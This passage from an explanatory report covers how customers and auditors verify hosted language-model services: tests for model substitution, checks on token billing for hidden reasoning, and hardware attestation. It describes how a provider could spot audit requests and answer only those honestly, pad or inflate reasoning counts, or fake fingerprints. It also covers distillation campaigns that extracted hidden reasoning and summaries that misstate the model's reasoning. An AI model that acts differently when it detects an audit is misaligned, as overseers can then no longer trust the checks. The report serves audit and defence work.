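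The test needs only one answer to each prompt. The auditor runs each answer through a local copy of the advertised model, measures how improbable each token was compared with what the model would typically write at that point, and combines these measurements into one score. A score above 3 means that the model would rarely have written that answer. Legitimate settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor first finds the one temperature that brings the average closest to zero. A substitute model's answers should still stand out after this adjustment. The auditor then counts the scores above 3 and compares the total with a threshold, set by running the local copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and taking the worst case. For short answers from one Qwen model, the auditor would flag an endpoint with more than seven such scores among 200 answers.

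On 26 ordinary endpoints for two open-weight models, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. When a tenth of the answers were replaced, a 200-request audit had at least 69% power in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute, model and answer length. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges, plus a few minutes of computing. The 1/r² rule doesn't apply in the same way because the auditor looks for individual odd answers instead of a shift in the average.

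Mei and colleagues also recalibrated two older tests, the MMD test and a rank-based test, to tolerate the same legitimate settings. The rank-based test, as *DiFR* (2025) explains, compares each endpoint answer with about 100 answers from a local copy and checks that its rank is equally likely to fall anywhere among them. Neither test detected a 10% substitution at all with 200 requests, because a threshold high enough to accept every legitimate setting also accepted the substitute.

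The new test detected the previous release of the Qwen model at most 7% of the time when the developer's own platform served it and the answers were long, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. It detected the same old model much more easily when another host served it. The results also depend heavily on which settings are listed as legitimate. When the researchers left repetition penalties off the list, the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits of short answers. The detection figures come from simulated cheating, in which the researchers mixed answers from the substitutes with answers from a local copy.

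One endpoint openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The researchers had set it aside as a special case. A customer who wanted the model without an added prompt might think the flag was justified.

### Moonshot's checks on companies that host its models

The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and many other companies host them. After complaints that the models behaved differently from host to host, Moonshot began testing the hosts. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own API. It measures how often the two agree on whether to call a tool, and how many of the host's tool calls follow the required format. One badly formed call can make a long task that relies on tools fail completely, so customers may notice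 these errors before any change in writing style.

The results from 15 November 2025 varied widely between hosts. For one version of Kimi K2, the host Nebius made 644 tool calls where the official API made 1,274, and its agreement score was 51%. For the K2 Thinking model, Google's Vertex service got the format right in 86% of its tool calls and Together in 85%, while Fireworks made no format errors.

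Moonshot also ran K2 Thinking several times on its own API and found that the runs agreed with each other only about 76% of the time. Moonshot therefore accepted any host above 73%, and only two fell below that. Without this comparison, a host scoring 75% would have looked badly broken.

The published figures also suggest a cause for many of the format errors. On the older model, four hosts scored between 72% and 73%, and SGLang, a free serving program, scored 73%. These hosts may have been running standard software without the extra step Moonshot recommends to force tool calls into the right format. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which introduced a broader set of tests alongside the K2.6 model, Moonshot AI attributed a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings.

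Moonshot knows better than anyone how its models should behave, and it helps hosts fix the problems it finds, but it also competes with them. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) presents the tests as a way to choose a provider and also promotes the official API's better performance. Customers can check some of the results themselves, because the company has published the test program and half of the requests. The broader set of tests takes about 15 hours on two eight-processor servers, so few customers will run it often.

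### Closed models

Closed models have no public reference copy, so an auditor checking a reseller has to compare it with the developer's own API. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Real Money, Fake Models* to check "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to closed models, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer them. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers and tested eight models on each of three services.

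Researchers tested 24 endpoints with a fingerprinting tool, which sends chosen questions and finds the closest match in a database of known models. Eleven endpoints matched the wrong model, and three more were suspiciously far from the official version. In trials where the researchers knew the true model, the tool missed 5% of substitutions and raised false alarms 3% of the time. The MMD test missed about 19% of substitutions.

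These tests may be more reliable at detecting that a service has substituted another model than at identifying the substitute. What two services sold as GPT-5 most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet scored only two to eight percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics exam. A model that small could hardly do so well, so the services were probably running a stronger model that the test didn't identify, or using a substitute for only some of the answers.

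Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, had the right fingerprint on all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 84% on the official API to about 37%. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the services had switched off or cut short the model's reasoning to save money.

Testing behaviour as well as identity can expose changes that a gateway makes without replacing the model. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, held 25-turn conversations through ten commercial gateways. They gave the model a preference early on, changed it halfway through and asked the model for it at the end. A gateway that quietly drops the beginning of a conversation to save tokens can fail this test even when it uses the right model. They reported silent model substitutions and worse memory among the gateways.

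None of these methods can check the developer. If OpenAI quietly replaced a model on its own API, an auditor who used that API as the reference would wrongly flag a reseller that still served the original model. Direct evidence requires cooperation, through either trusted hardware or recomputation by someone who has the weights.

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a method that requires a different kind of cooperation. Reasoning models often show users a short summary of their hidden reasoning, and the method puts a watermark in that summary. Before the service opens, a trusted auditor assigns each model a secret list of tokens and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those tokens more often in its summaries. Later the auditor counts how many of the listed tokens appear. A summary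 from another model should contain fewer of them.

In tests on four models with between 1.5 and 7 billion weights, which is tiny by commercial standards, the auditor detected at least 97% of substituted summaries on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A larger weakness is that the watermark identifies only the model that wrote the summary, so a provider could use the advertised model for the summary and a cheaper one for the answer, which is what the customer is paying for. Rewriting the summaries through another language reduced average detection to 79%, and a substitute trained to imitate watermarked summaries passed the test up to 63% of the time. The scheme is therefore better at helping a provider prove its good faith than at catching one that is trying to cheat.

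### Watching one endpoint over time

An auditor without a reference copy can still check whether an endpoint has changed. Gao and colleagues point out that the reference sample can come from the same API at an earlier date. For example, the auditor can save the answers from January, send the same prompts in March and run the same test.

Comparing an endpoint's answers over time works for closed models too, but it can't detect a substitute that was there from the start or distinguish a secret swap from a routine software update. With a 5% false-alarm rate, daily tests would flag an unchanged endpoint about 18 times a year, so frequent testing requires a stricter threshold, and therefore more answers per test to detect real changes.

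The faults that degraded Anthropic's Claude models in 2025 would have been a hard case for this method. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that on 5 August the company began sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer conversations, which gave worse answers. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

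On 25 August Anthropic introduced two more faults. One sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so the answer to an English question might contain Thai or Chinese characters. The other came from a change to the code that selects tokens. The change exposed a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the company's chips, and the bug sometimes removed the most probable next token. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

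Users had started complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual complaints until late in the month. Its own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company fixed or reversed most of the faults during September and, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), closed the incident on 17 September.

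By the 1/r² rule, finding a fault that affects 0.8% of answers takes about 16,000 times as many answers as finding one that affects them all. At the 16% peak, which lasted an hour, it takes 39 times as many. Anthropic's routing also tended to keep sending a user to the same server, so an auditor with one account might have seen the fault constantly or not at all. By contrast, a single answer containing stray Thai characters was enough to reveal that fault. Thousands of customers doing ordinary work probably had a better chance of noticing these faults than any auditor with a fixed set of prompts.

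Privacy controls slowed the diagnosis. They limit how and when Anthropic's engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the faulty answers. The controls protected users' privacy from the provider's own staff, but they also meant those users waited longer for a fix. Anthropic planned to run quality tests continuously on its live systems, build tools for investigating complaints without giving up privacy, and keep asking users to send in bad answers, but it did not propose loosening the controls.

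The company also says it never lowers a model's quality because of demand or server load. Its account of the faults is detailed and includes embarrassing facts, which makes it more believable. But a customer in August 2025 could not have told from the answers whether the cause was a compiler bug or deliberate cost-cutting.

### When the provider recognises the auditor

All these tests assume the provider treats the auditor like any other customer. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that looks for signs of an audit, such as public benchmark questions or repeated prompts. It answers those requests with the advertised model and all others with a cheaper one. It could also substitute less often when traffic looks suspicious. A provider could likewise recognize Moonshot's public test requests and answer them with the advertised model, which may be one reason Moonshot keeps the other half private.

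Security measures make auditors easier to spot, even if nobody intends it. Providers have good reason to watch for distillation, in which someone copies a model by sending it large numbers of systematic requests, and an auditor's requests look much the same. Rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can make, protect the service from overload and slow copying. They also force an auditor to spread a large test over many days, during which the endpoint may change, or over several accounts, which looks like an attempt to get around the limits. Asking the provider for a higher limit reveals the audit. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not contact the shadow services during their study because that might have changed how the endpoints behaved.

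A provider's rules for detecting distillation can also identify likely auditors. Like filter thresholds, these rules should stay private, so outsiders can't see whether the provider uses them to single out auditors.

No analysis of the answers can reveal substitution if the provider recognises every audit request and answers it with the advertised model, because the auditor receives exactly what a faithful provider would have sent. If the provider recognises only half of the audit requests, a 10% substitution rate looks like 5%, and by the 1/r² rule the number of answers needed rises from the table's 25,000 to 100,000. If it can't tell auditors from customers, it has to treat them alike, so the audit's result also applies to customers, within the usual sampling error.

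Any guarantee from such a test therefore depends on the provider being unable to tell the auditor from other users. Cai and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no software method available to users could reliably expose a determined provider in every case. Mei and colleagues guarantee a false-alarm rate of about 5% or less for any configuration on their list, but their power figures assume that the provider chooses at random which requests to replace. They also note that other researchers have found ways to fake a model's fingerprint.

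Their test makes it easier for audit queries to blend in with ordinary traffic. It sends 200 ordinary prompts, including real conversations, once each, whereas the MMD test repeats the same fragments of Wikipedia. It also needs only the text of the endpoint's answers, so a customer of an open-weight host could apply it to answers already received during normal work, after calibrating it on similar prompts. The host could pass such an audit only if it had served that customer properly.

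## Hidden reasoning and bills that customers cannot check

A provider can run the model it advertises and still overcharge for it. Providers usually list one price per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and a higher price per million output tokens (the text the model writes). Customers can estimate the charge for any text they can see.

Customers can't check the number of hidden reasoning tokens, which providers also charge for as output. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *CoIn* that these tokens often outnumber those in the answer by ten to one or more, so most of a bill can be for text that the customer never sees.

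### Why providers hide the reasoning

OpenAI began hiding its models' reasoning in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. The company said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. It argued that the reasoning might reveal a plan to manipulate a user, but only if OpenAI had not trained the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. OpenAI therefore wanted to avoid such training, but it didn't want to show users the resulting reasoning. ChatGPT users saw a summary instead.

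According to a comment in the forum discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, Anthropic never used a summariser for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its API later returned summaries of its models' reasoning, starting with Claude 4. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google's Gemini 2.5 models also return summaries.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company's API now gives customers the full reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which they can't read. The customer's software sends these blocks back with the next message so that the model has the full context. In June 2026 a Claude Code user looked for the reasoning in the program's log files and reported finding a 600-character signature and no text (McCanna, 2026, *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*).

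### The case from distillation

In 2024, OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding reasoning. Providers now mostly cite safety. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls reasoning a prime target for people who want to copy a model. With the reasoning, they can train a student model on the steps that led to an answer as well as the answer itself. The student may learn a dangerous skill this way without learning the original model's refusals.

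O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in OpenAI's tests, student models trained on the exact reasoning text did better at coding and defensive security work than those trained on summaries. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that defenses against distillation break easily after reinforcement learning.

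Rivals want the material. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign, first seen in early July 2026, that specifically targeted the hidden reasoning. The operators manipulated their interactions with the models rather than breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases.

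On 12 October 2026 Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the same result as a number of extracted reasoning tokens "10 to 100 times lower" than before. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that this is the company's own estimate. Anthropic also acknowledged that it hadn't yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to get around all the new protections together. The estimate can include only the extraction Anthropic detects, so an undetected campaign would make the reduction look larger than it was.

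OpenAI reported a different measure in November. O'Shei writes that the success rate of OpenAI's own test attacks at extracting reasoning from earlier prompts fell from 54.0% on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra.

These figures support a security case for protecting the exact text, but not for preventing customers from checking the number of tokens, since someone distilling the model learns almost nothing from an accurate count.

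### What customers can no longer check

Customers use the reasoning for more than checking bills. O'Shei argues that it often shows the first sign that an automated agent is going wrong, and that hiding it lets a bad process run longer. McCanna warns people to learn how the logs work before promising anyone an audit trail.

A summary of hidden reasoning is a poor substitute for the original if outsiders cannot compare the two. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) recovered hidden reasoning and found that, for Claude models, it was about five times as long as the summaries. The researchers then examined 33 summaries of work on competition mathematics, 18 from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol. One summary presented a value as definite when the model had recalled it only tentatively. Another covered only the end of the reasoning, which was about formatting the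 answer and contained no mathematics. In 9 of the 18 Opus cases, the model stated the answer before deriving it, which matters to anyone who reads the reasoning as an account of how the model reached that answer. The sample is too small to give an error rate, but it shows that the summaries can mislead.

The evidence on token counts is more reassuring. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* compared the length of recovered reasoning with the token counts reported by providers. For GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two figures agreed to within 1% in more than 99% of cases. The comparison was meant to check the recovered text, but if a provider had routinely inflated its counts by 20%, the figures would clearly have differed.

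That check covered two models on one set of mathematics questions. Outsiders will struggle to repeat it because it depended on the kind of extraction that OpenAI and Anthropic have since worked to stop. Their defences against distillers have probably also closed one of the few ways for outsiders to check bills.

### What a 20 per cent overcount costs

Suppose a company sends 100,000 requests a month to a reasoning model. Each request has 1,000 input tokens, 400 answer tokens and 4,000 hidden reasoning tokens. The provider charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. These numbers are invented, but Sun and colleagues often found the same ten-to-one ratio of reasoning tokens to answer tokens.

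| Item | Actual tokens per month | Honest charge | Charge if the provider overcounts hidden tokens by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 100 million | $500 | $500 |
| Visible answers | 40 million | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Hidden reasoning | 400 million | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| Total | | $11,500 | $13,500 |

The overcount adds $2,000 a month, or $24,000 a year, and raises the whole bill by about 17%. The customer can check the first two lines against its own records, but those lines make up only 13% of the correct total. An average of 4,800 reasoning tokens instead of 4,000 would look like slightly longer reasoning.

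Competition offers some protection. The company can see that a finished task costs it 13.5 cents. If another provider does equally good work for 12 cents, the company can switch without needing to know whether either provider reports its token counts honestly. This protection is weaker for a customer that has built its software around one model, or whose tasks are too varied to compare.

Security measures can also raise a customer's bill even when the provider charges honestly. Anthropic's API now rejects some requests in which the customer has edited the conversation before a thinking block, because distillers often do this. Customers with legitimate reasons for editing can have the affected blocks dropped, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase output tokens. Charges for wrongly blocked requests probably matter less. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic charges for them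 only in categories where its false-positive rate is below 0.1%. At that rate, the example company would have fewer than 100 requests wrongly blocked a month, with input worth about 50 cents.

### Counting tokens without reading them

CoIn is a method for checking the number of tokens in a model's hidden reasoning while revealing little of it. It relies on hashes, which are short strings computed from data. In practice, nobody can find different data that gives the same hash.

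The provider cuts the reasoning into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. It uses an embedding model chosen by the auditor to turn each token and each block into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It hashes the numbers for each token, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the final hash is its root. Once the auditor has the root, any token the provider alters will no longer match it.

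The tree for the example's 4,000 reasoning tokens has 4,096 places at the bottom, because the number must be a power of two, and 12 levels of pairing above them. A customer who suspects an overcharge picks some of the blocks and, by default, a tenth of the tokens in each. The provider then reveals each chosen token's numbers and the 12 neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the root. A mismatch suggests that the provider has fabricated something.

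The tree is meant to stop a provider from just reporting a higher token count, but a provider could still pad the reasoning with filler and commit to all of it. CoIn therefore adds two small classifiers, which check that the sampled tokens belong in their block and that the block is relevant to the answer. If the first sample fails, the customer can test more blocks. If the audit never passes, the customer can ask to see the reasoning itself.

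Sun and colleagues tested this by padding reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. CoIn caught up to 94.7% of cases on average when the padding was three times as long as the genuine reasoning. When only 10% of the tokens were forged, it caught 40.1%. The example's 20% overcount is much closer to the second case.

If each audit has an independent 40.1% chance of catching the padding, five audits will catch it at least once about 92% of the time. But repeating the audit also gives an honest provider more chances to fail. The classifier that compares blocks with answers wrongly rejected about 12% of genuine samples, partly because some real reasoning contributes nothing directly to the answer. A customer would therefore have to show that a provider fails more often than an honest one does. An honest provider that fails an audit also has to disclose the text that CoIn was supposed to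 keep private. This gives providers a reason to refuse the scheme, which can't work without their cooperation.

Even with that cooperation, the root commits the provider to a text but doesn't prove that the model wrote it while answering the question. Hoque and colleagues showed that a provider could exploit this gap to inflate its counts by 1,469% on average without being caught, which would turn an honest $100 charge for reasoning into about $1,569. Both their provider and the one in the CoIn experiments were simulated, so neither result is evidence that a real company inflates its bills.

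### Predicting how long the reasoning should be

*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example in which an API reports 2,624 reasoning tokens for one request. To check whether such a count is plausible, the paper's method, PALACE, trains a model to predict the length of the hidden reasoning from the prompt and the answer. The auditor flags a provider whose reported counts are far from the predictions.

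The auditor doesn't need to see any reasoning from the request it is checking. But a model can use very different amounts of reasoning to reach the same answer, so the auditor has to accept a wide range of counts, which can hide a modest overcharge. The provider also writes the answer used to predict the count, so it could raise the prediction by making the answer longer. When Hoque and colleagues lengthened answers without changing their meaning, the predicted amount of reasoning grew by 30% on average, more than enough to cover the example's 20% overcount.

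PALACE also assumes the provider is honest about the sample data used to tune the predictor to a particular subject. A provider that corrupted this data could inflate its counts by 247%. The method may still help catch accidents, such as a software fault that bills 50,000 reasoning tokens for a one-line question, but it can't establish the actual count.

### Charging by the character

Even visible text doesn't have a unique token count. The word "counting" can be one token, two ("count" and "ing"), or eight (one per letter), and all three look the same on screen. Velasco and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* that a provider paid by the token earns more by reporting a split with more tokens than the one the model used.

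They proved that the only way to remove this incentive is to make a token's price depend on its characters. If two ways of splitting a word had different prices, the provider would gain by reporting the dearer one. Every split must therefore cost the same, including the split into single letters. With p for price:

p(counting) = p(count) + p(ing) = p(c) + p(o) + p(u) + … + p(g)

If every character has the same price, the customer pays by the character. A provider can set that price to keep its average profit margin unchanged. For instance, if its tokens average four characters, $25 per million tokens becomes $6.25 per million characters. Its margin on a particular request may change because the computing cost still depends on tokens.

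A provider might offer to publish the probabilities the model gave to each possible next token, so that customers could spot an unlikely split of the text into tokens. Velasco and colleagues showed that finding the longest plausible split is then computationally hard, but that a dishonest provider could still overcharge significantly in many cases by using their shortcut for finding a fairly long one.

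Charging by the character would let customers check the bill for visible answers by counting. It would help much less with hidden reasoning, because customers can't count characters they can't see, and a provider could invent text and charge for it. Publishing the reasoning but still charging by the token would also leave room for overcharging. Hoque and colleagues tested a statistical auditor that looks for suspicious patterns in reported counts, and found that a provider could still overcount by about 51% undetected when the customer could read all the reasoning.

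### Letting an auditor read the reasoning

The case for keeping exact reasoning from the public is strong under the four questions for judging a secret, since distillers gain from it and a provider can't take back a copy. But a provider could show it to a smaller audience. According to McCanna, Anthropic makes the full thinking output available under an enterprise agreement, and outside investigators working on site have read raw reasoning at some companies.

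An auditor could check bills in the same way. After the bill arrives, the example company might choose 400 of its 100,000 monthly requests at random and authorise an auditor to read their reasoning on the provider's machines. The auditor would recount the tokens, compare each summary with the original reasoning and take away only the results. Reasoning from 400 requests would be of little use for distillation, compared with the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February accusation.

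A direct recount would also need far fewer requests than the statistical tests for model substitution, because the log of the tokens the model produced gives an exact count to compare with the bill. If the provider had overcounted in 1% of requests, a random sample of 400 would include at least one overcounted request about 98% of the time.

The provider must not be able to replace the hidden reasoning after it bills the customer and before the audit. Encrypted thinking blocks might help, since customers receive them with the answers and could keep them until an auditor asks the provider to decrypt them. Privacy is manageable when the customer chooses which of its requests to have audited, but the reasoning may contain information about the customer's users, who would also need some protection from the auditor.

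Even an auditor who reads the reasoning text can't tell how much reasoning a question needed, because padding can look like thoroughness and genuine reasoning can be repetitive. The auditor also can't prove from the text alone that the model produced it while answering the billed request. Hoque and colleagues conclude that honest billing requires evidence the provider doesn't control, such as attestation from trusted hardware, a cryptographic proof or a rerun by a third party.

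## How hardware attestation proves what software a server runs

Remote attestation gives customers evidence of what software a server has loaded, so they don't have to rely only on the provider's word. The server's hardware signs a report of that software, and the customer's software checks the report before sending a prompt.

The provider's software runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of the processor. Early TEEs had little memory and needed specially written programs. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a newer kind called the confidential virtual machine. It runs ordinary software as if on a separate computer, and the processor encrypts its memory.

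### From the chip's key to the encrypted connection

At the factory, the manufacturer builds a private key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Only the chip can sign with the private key, so anyone can use the public key to check that a signature came from that chip. Some chips use the built-in key to certify a second key, which signs the attestation reports.

When the server starts, each piece of software measures the next one before running it. Measuring a file means computing its hash. The hardware adds each measurement to a register, a small store that software can extend but can't overwrite:

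new value = hash(old value joined with measurement)

The final value therefore depends on every piece of software and on the order in which the server loaded them.

The customer's software then requests a report and supplies a fresh random number, called a nonce. The chip signs a report containing the register's value, the nonce and some settings, such as whether debugging is off. The nonce stops a provider from reusing an old report from a server that was running the expected software. The customer's software checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the nonce matches the one it sent and that the register's value matches a published value.

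A provider could still obtain a genuine report from an honest server and then send the customer's prompt to a different one. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for private AI services with an open-source prototype, prevents this by tying the encrypted connection to the report. The software inside the TEE generates a pair of encryption keys when it starts and keeps the private key inside the TEE. The signed report includes a hash of the nonce joined with the public key. The customer's software recomputes this hash from the public key it received and encrypts the prompt only if the result matches the hash in the report. A different server can't decrypt the prompt because it doesn't have the private key.

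In OpenPcc, a checking service run by Intel supplies the nonce. The service examines evidence from both the Intel processor and the Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model, then signs a single token covering both. This takes about two seconds, so the system reuses each token for up to five minutes.

The customer's software also determines how strict the check is. OpenPcc's prototype accepts processors that Intel's service reports as out of date, which could leave customers exposed to flaws that Intel has already fixed.

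### One changed file

Real hashes are too long to work through by hand, so suppose that every measurement is a three-digit number. The register starts at zero, and the hardware updates it by multiplying the old value by seven, adding the measurement and keeping the last three digits. The provider publishes 858 as the correct final value, then replaces the serving program with a version that saves every prompt.

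| Software, in loading order | Published measurement | Register | Measurement on the altered server | Register on the altered server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Operating system | 085 | 969 | 085 | 969 |
| Serving program | 730 | 513 | 194 | 977 |
| Settings file | 267 | 858 | 267 | 106 |

The last file is the same on both servers, but the altered server's register ends at 106 instead of 858, so the customer's software won't connect. The altered program can't remove its measurement from the register, because the operating system recorded it before the program started and the hardware only allows additions.

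With this toy rule, the provider could still cheat by loading one more file with a measurement of 116, which would bring the register back to 858. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a file when the rule uses a real hash.

### Why the software has to be open to inspection

The provider could still publish 106 as the correct value, and every check would then pass on a server that saves every prompt. A matching hash shows only that the server loaded the software the provider listed, so someone outside the company has to find out what that software does.

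Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) likewise says that customers who can't audit the software that handles their data have to trust the company that owns the model, though the data may still be safe.

Publishing the source code helps only if outsiders can match it to the hash in the chip's report. Compiling the same code twice often produces slightly different files, because the compiler may insert the time or the name of a folder. A reproducible build removes these differences. Anyone can then compile the published code, hash the result and compare it with the reported value.

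A provider could also show researchers a harmless version and give one targeted customer a different "correct" value. To guard against this, the provider must list every version in a public append-only log, and customers' software refuses any server whose version is missing. Such logs typically use a Merkle tree, the chain of paired hashes that CoIn uses for hidden reasoning. Anyone who keeps an old root can detect whether the provider has removed or changed an earlier entry.

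This arrangement follows Kerckhoffs's principle closely. Everyone can study the software, and the secrets are keys inside the chips.

Attestation can also identify a model without revealing its weights, provided that the software inside the TEE hashes the weights and puts the result in the report. Customers could then see whether the model had changed. Cai and colleagues therefore saw TEEs as a possible way to prove which model answers, if providers adopt them. Attested software could also count the tokens, so customers would know how the provider had calculated the bill, though the model could still generate unnecessary reasoning tokens.

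Publishing code for review does not protect users from flaws that reviewers miss. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes attacks that year on two small companies that sell TEE-based privacy. At Phala, attackers breached a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the TEE worked as intended, but the attested software inside it had a flaw. Another company, which had been reviewing NEAR AI's software since July, had noticed part of the weakness by August but missed the steps the attacker used.

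Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, also missed a separate flaw in the encryption offered by Venice, a reseller. Miller found that the only professional audit of this software was one in 2025, of a component the services share.

### What outsiders can inspect in each system

Among large companies, Apple has gone furthest in letting outsiders see what software its servers run. It launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company lists the measurements of all the system's software in a public log and publishes every production version. Users' devices send data only to servers whose attested software appears in the log.

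Apple allows itself up to 90 days between listing a version in the log and publishing it, so a harmful version could run for weeks before researchers could examine it, although the log would stop Apple from later denying that it had approved it. Apple publishes the software mostly in compiled form, with only some of the source code. As *OpenPcc* points out, researchers can confirm what is running but can't rebuild it themselves. Apple also makes the chips, so the company that runs the service also certifies the hardware.

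Google's *Private AI Compute* describes a similar service that runs Gemini models on Google's own processors, called TPUs. Google rates the protection on these processors as "comparable to a typical TEE". *OpenPcc* reports that Google publishes neither the source code nor the compiled software, so outsiders depend heavily on an audit that Google paid for. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), Google hired the security firm to review selected parts of the system, starting in spring 2025.

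Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days on that audit (NCC Group, 2025). They examined the overall design, the TPU platform and the encrypted connections, among other things, but not the confidential-computing platform built on AMD's processors or the phone apps that use the service. Google has published the code library that sets up its encrypted, attested connections, so outsiders can check that part themselves.

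Meta's Private Processing uses confidential virtual machines to handle AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. When Meta announced the system in 2025, the company planned to have users' devices check the software against a record kept by another company, and to let researchers examine the software.

Nvidia sells the hardware for such services instead of running one. In confidential mode, its GPUs produce their own attestation reports and encrypt the data they exchange with the CPU. A customer still needs to know what software the provider runs on them.

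Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added encrypted processing to its Model Vault service in September 2026. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere plans to publish the full serving software so independent auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak data. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* says Intel's service independently checks the attestation reports.

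OpenAI's version is newer. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company introduced its plans for private inference on 29 September and began testing with a small group of business customers in November. OpenAI says the hardware will keep prompts and answers encrypted during processing and let others verify this. Whether outsiders can check more than the hash will depend on what OpenAI publishes about the software.

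Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design that the company had not committed to turning into a product at the time of publication. In this design, a small program called a loader is the only part of the model server that can decrypt prompts or weights. A separate server releases the decryption keys only after the loader has proved which software it is running. This lets Anthropic change the rest of the model server often without putting the data at risk. The company was also considering letting other parties check the loader and control some of the keys, which would make its promise to protect the data much easier to believe.

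In September 2026 Anthropic announced a different kind of protection for business customers. Their stored data stays in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI测试“私密推理”*, 2026). This limits what Anthropic's staff can read later, but doesn't show customers what software processed their prompts.

| System | Status in late 2026 | What outsiders can inspect |
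|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | In use | Public log, compiled software, some source code |
| Google Private AI Compute | In use | Report of a commissioned audit, code for encrypted connections |
| Meta Private Processing | In use | Outside record of approved software, software for researchers |
| Nvidia confidential computing | On sale as hardware | The GPU's attestation report; the rest depends on the provider |
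| Cohere Model Vault | Encrypted version announced in September | Attestation reports, and the serving software once Cohere publishes it |
| OpenAI Private Inference | Small customer test | Attestation, according to the company |
| Anthropic confidential inference | Published as research in 2025 | Design papers |

### What the protection costs

Confidential mode slows a service mainly because the hardware has to encrypt data moving between chips. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, compared the same models with the protection on and off. The first token took 21.8% longer to arrive for a small Mistral model and 27.8% longer for a larger Qwen model. Total output fell by 15.0% and 17.5%. (The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the loss by the lower, confidential output.)

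The *OpenPcc* prototype also used an H100 but lost less speed. Its median delay to the first token was 6.73% longer than that of an unprotected service with the same layout, and it produced later tokens 3.78% more slowly. Different software and workloads probably explain much of the gap between the two studies.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found performance losses from confidential computing of only 1 to 3% on Nvidia's newer B200 with well-configured software. Standard software could lose 30 to 40%. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in a low figure, but they also explain what causes the slowdown. The GPU's calculations run at full speed, but each instruction the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because it passes through an encrypted channel.

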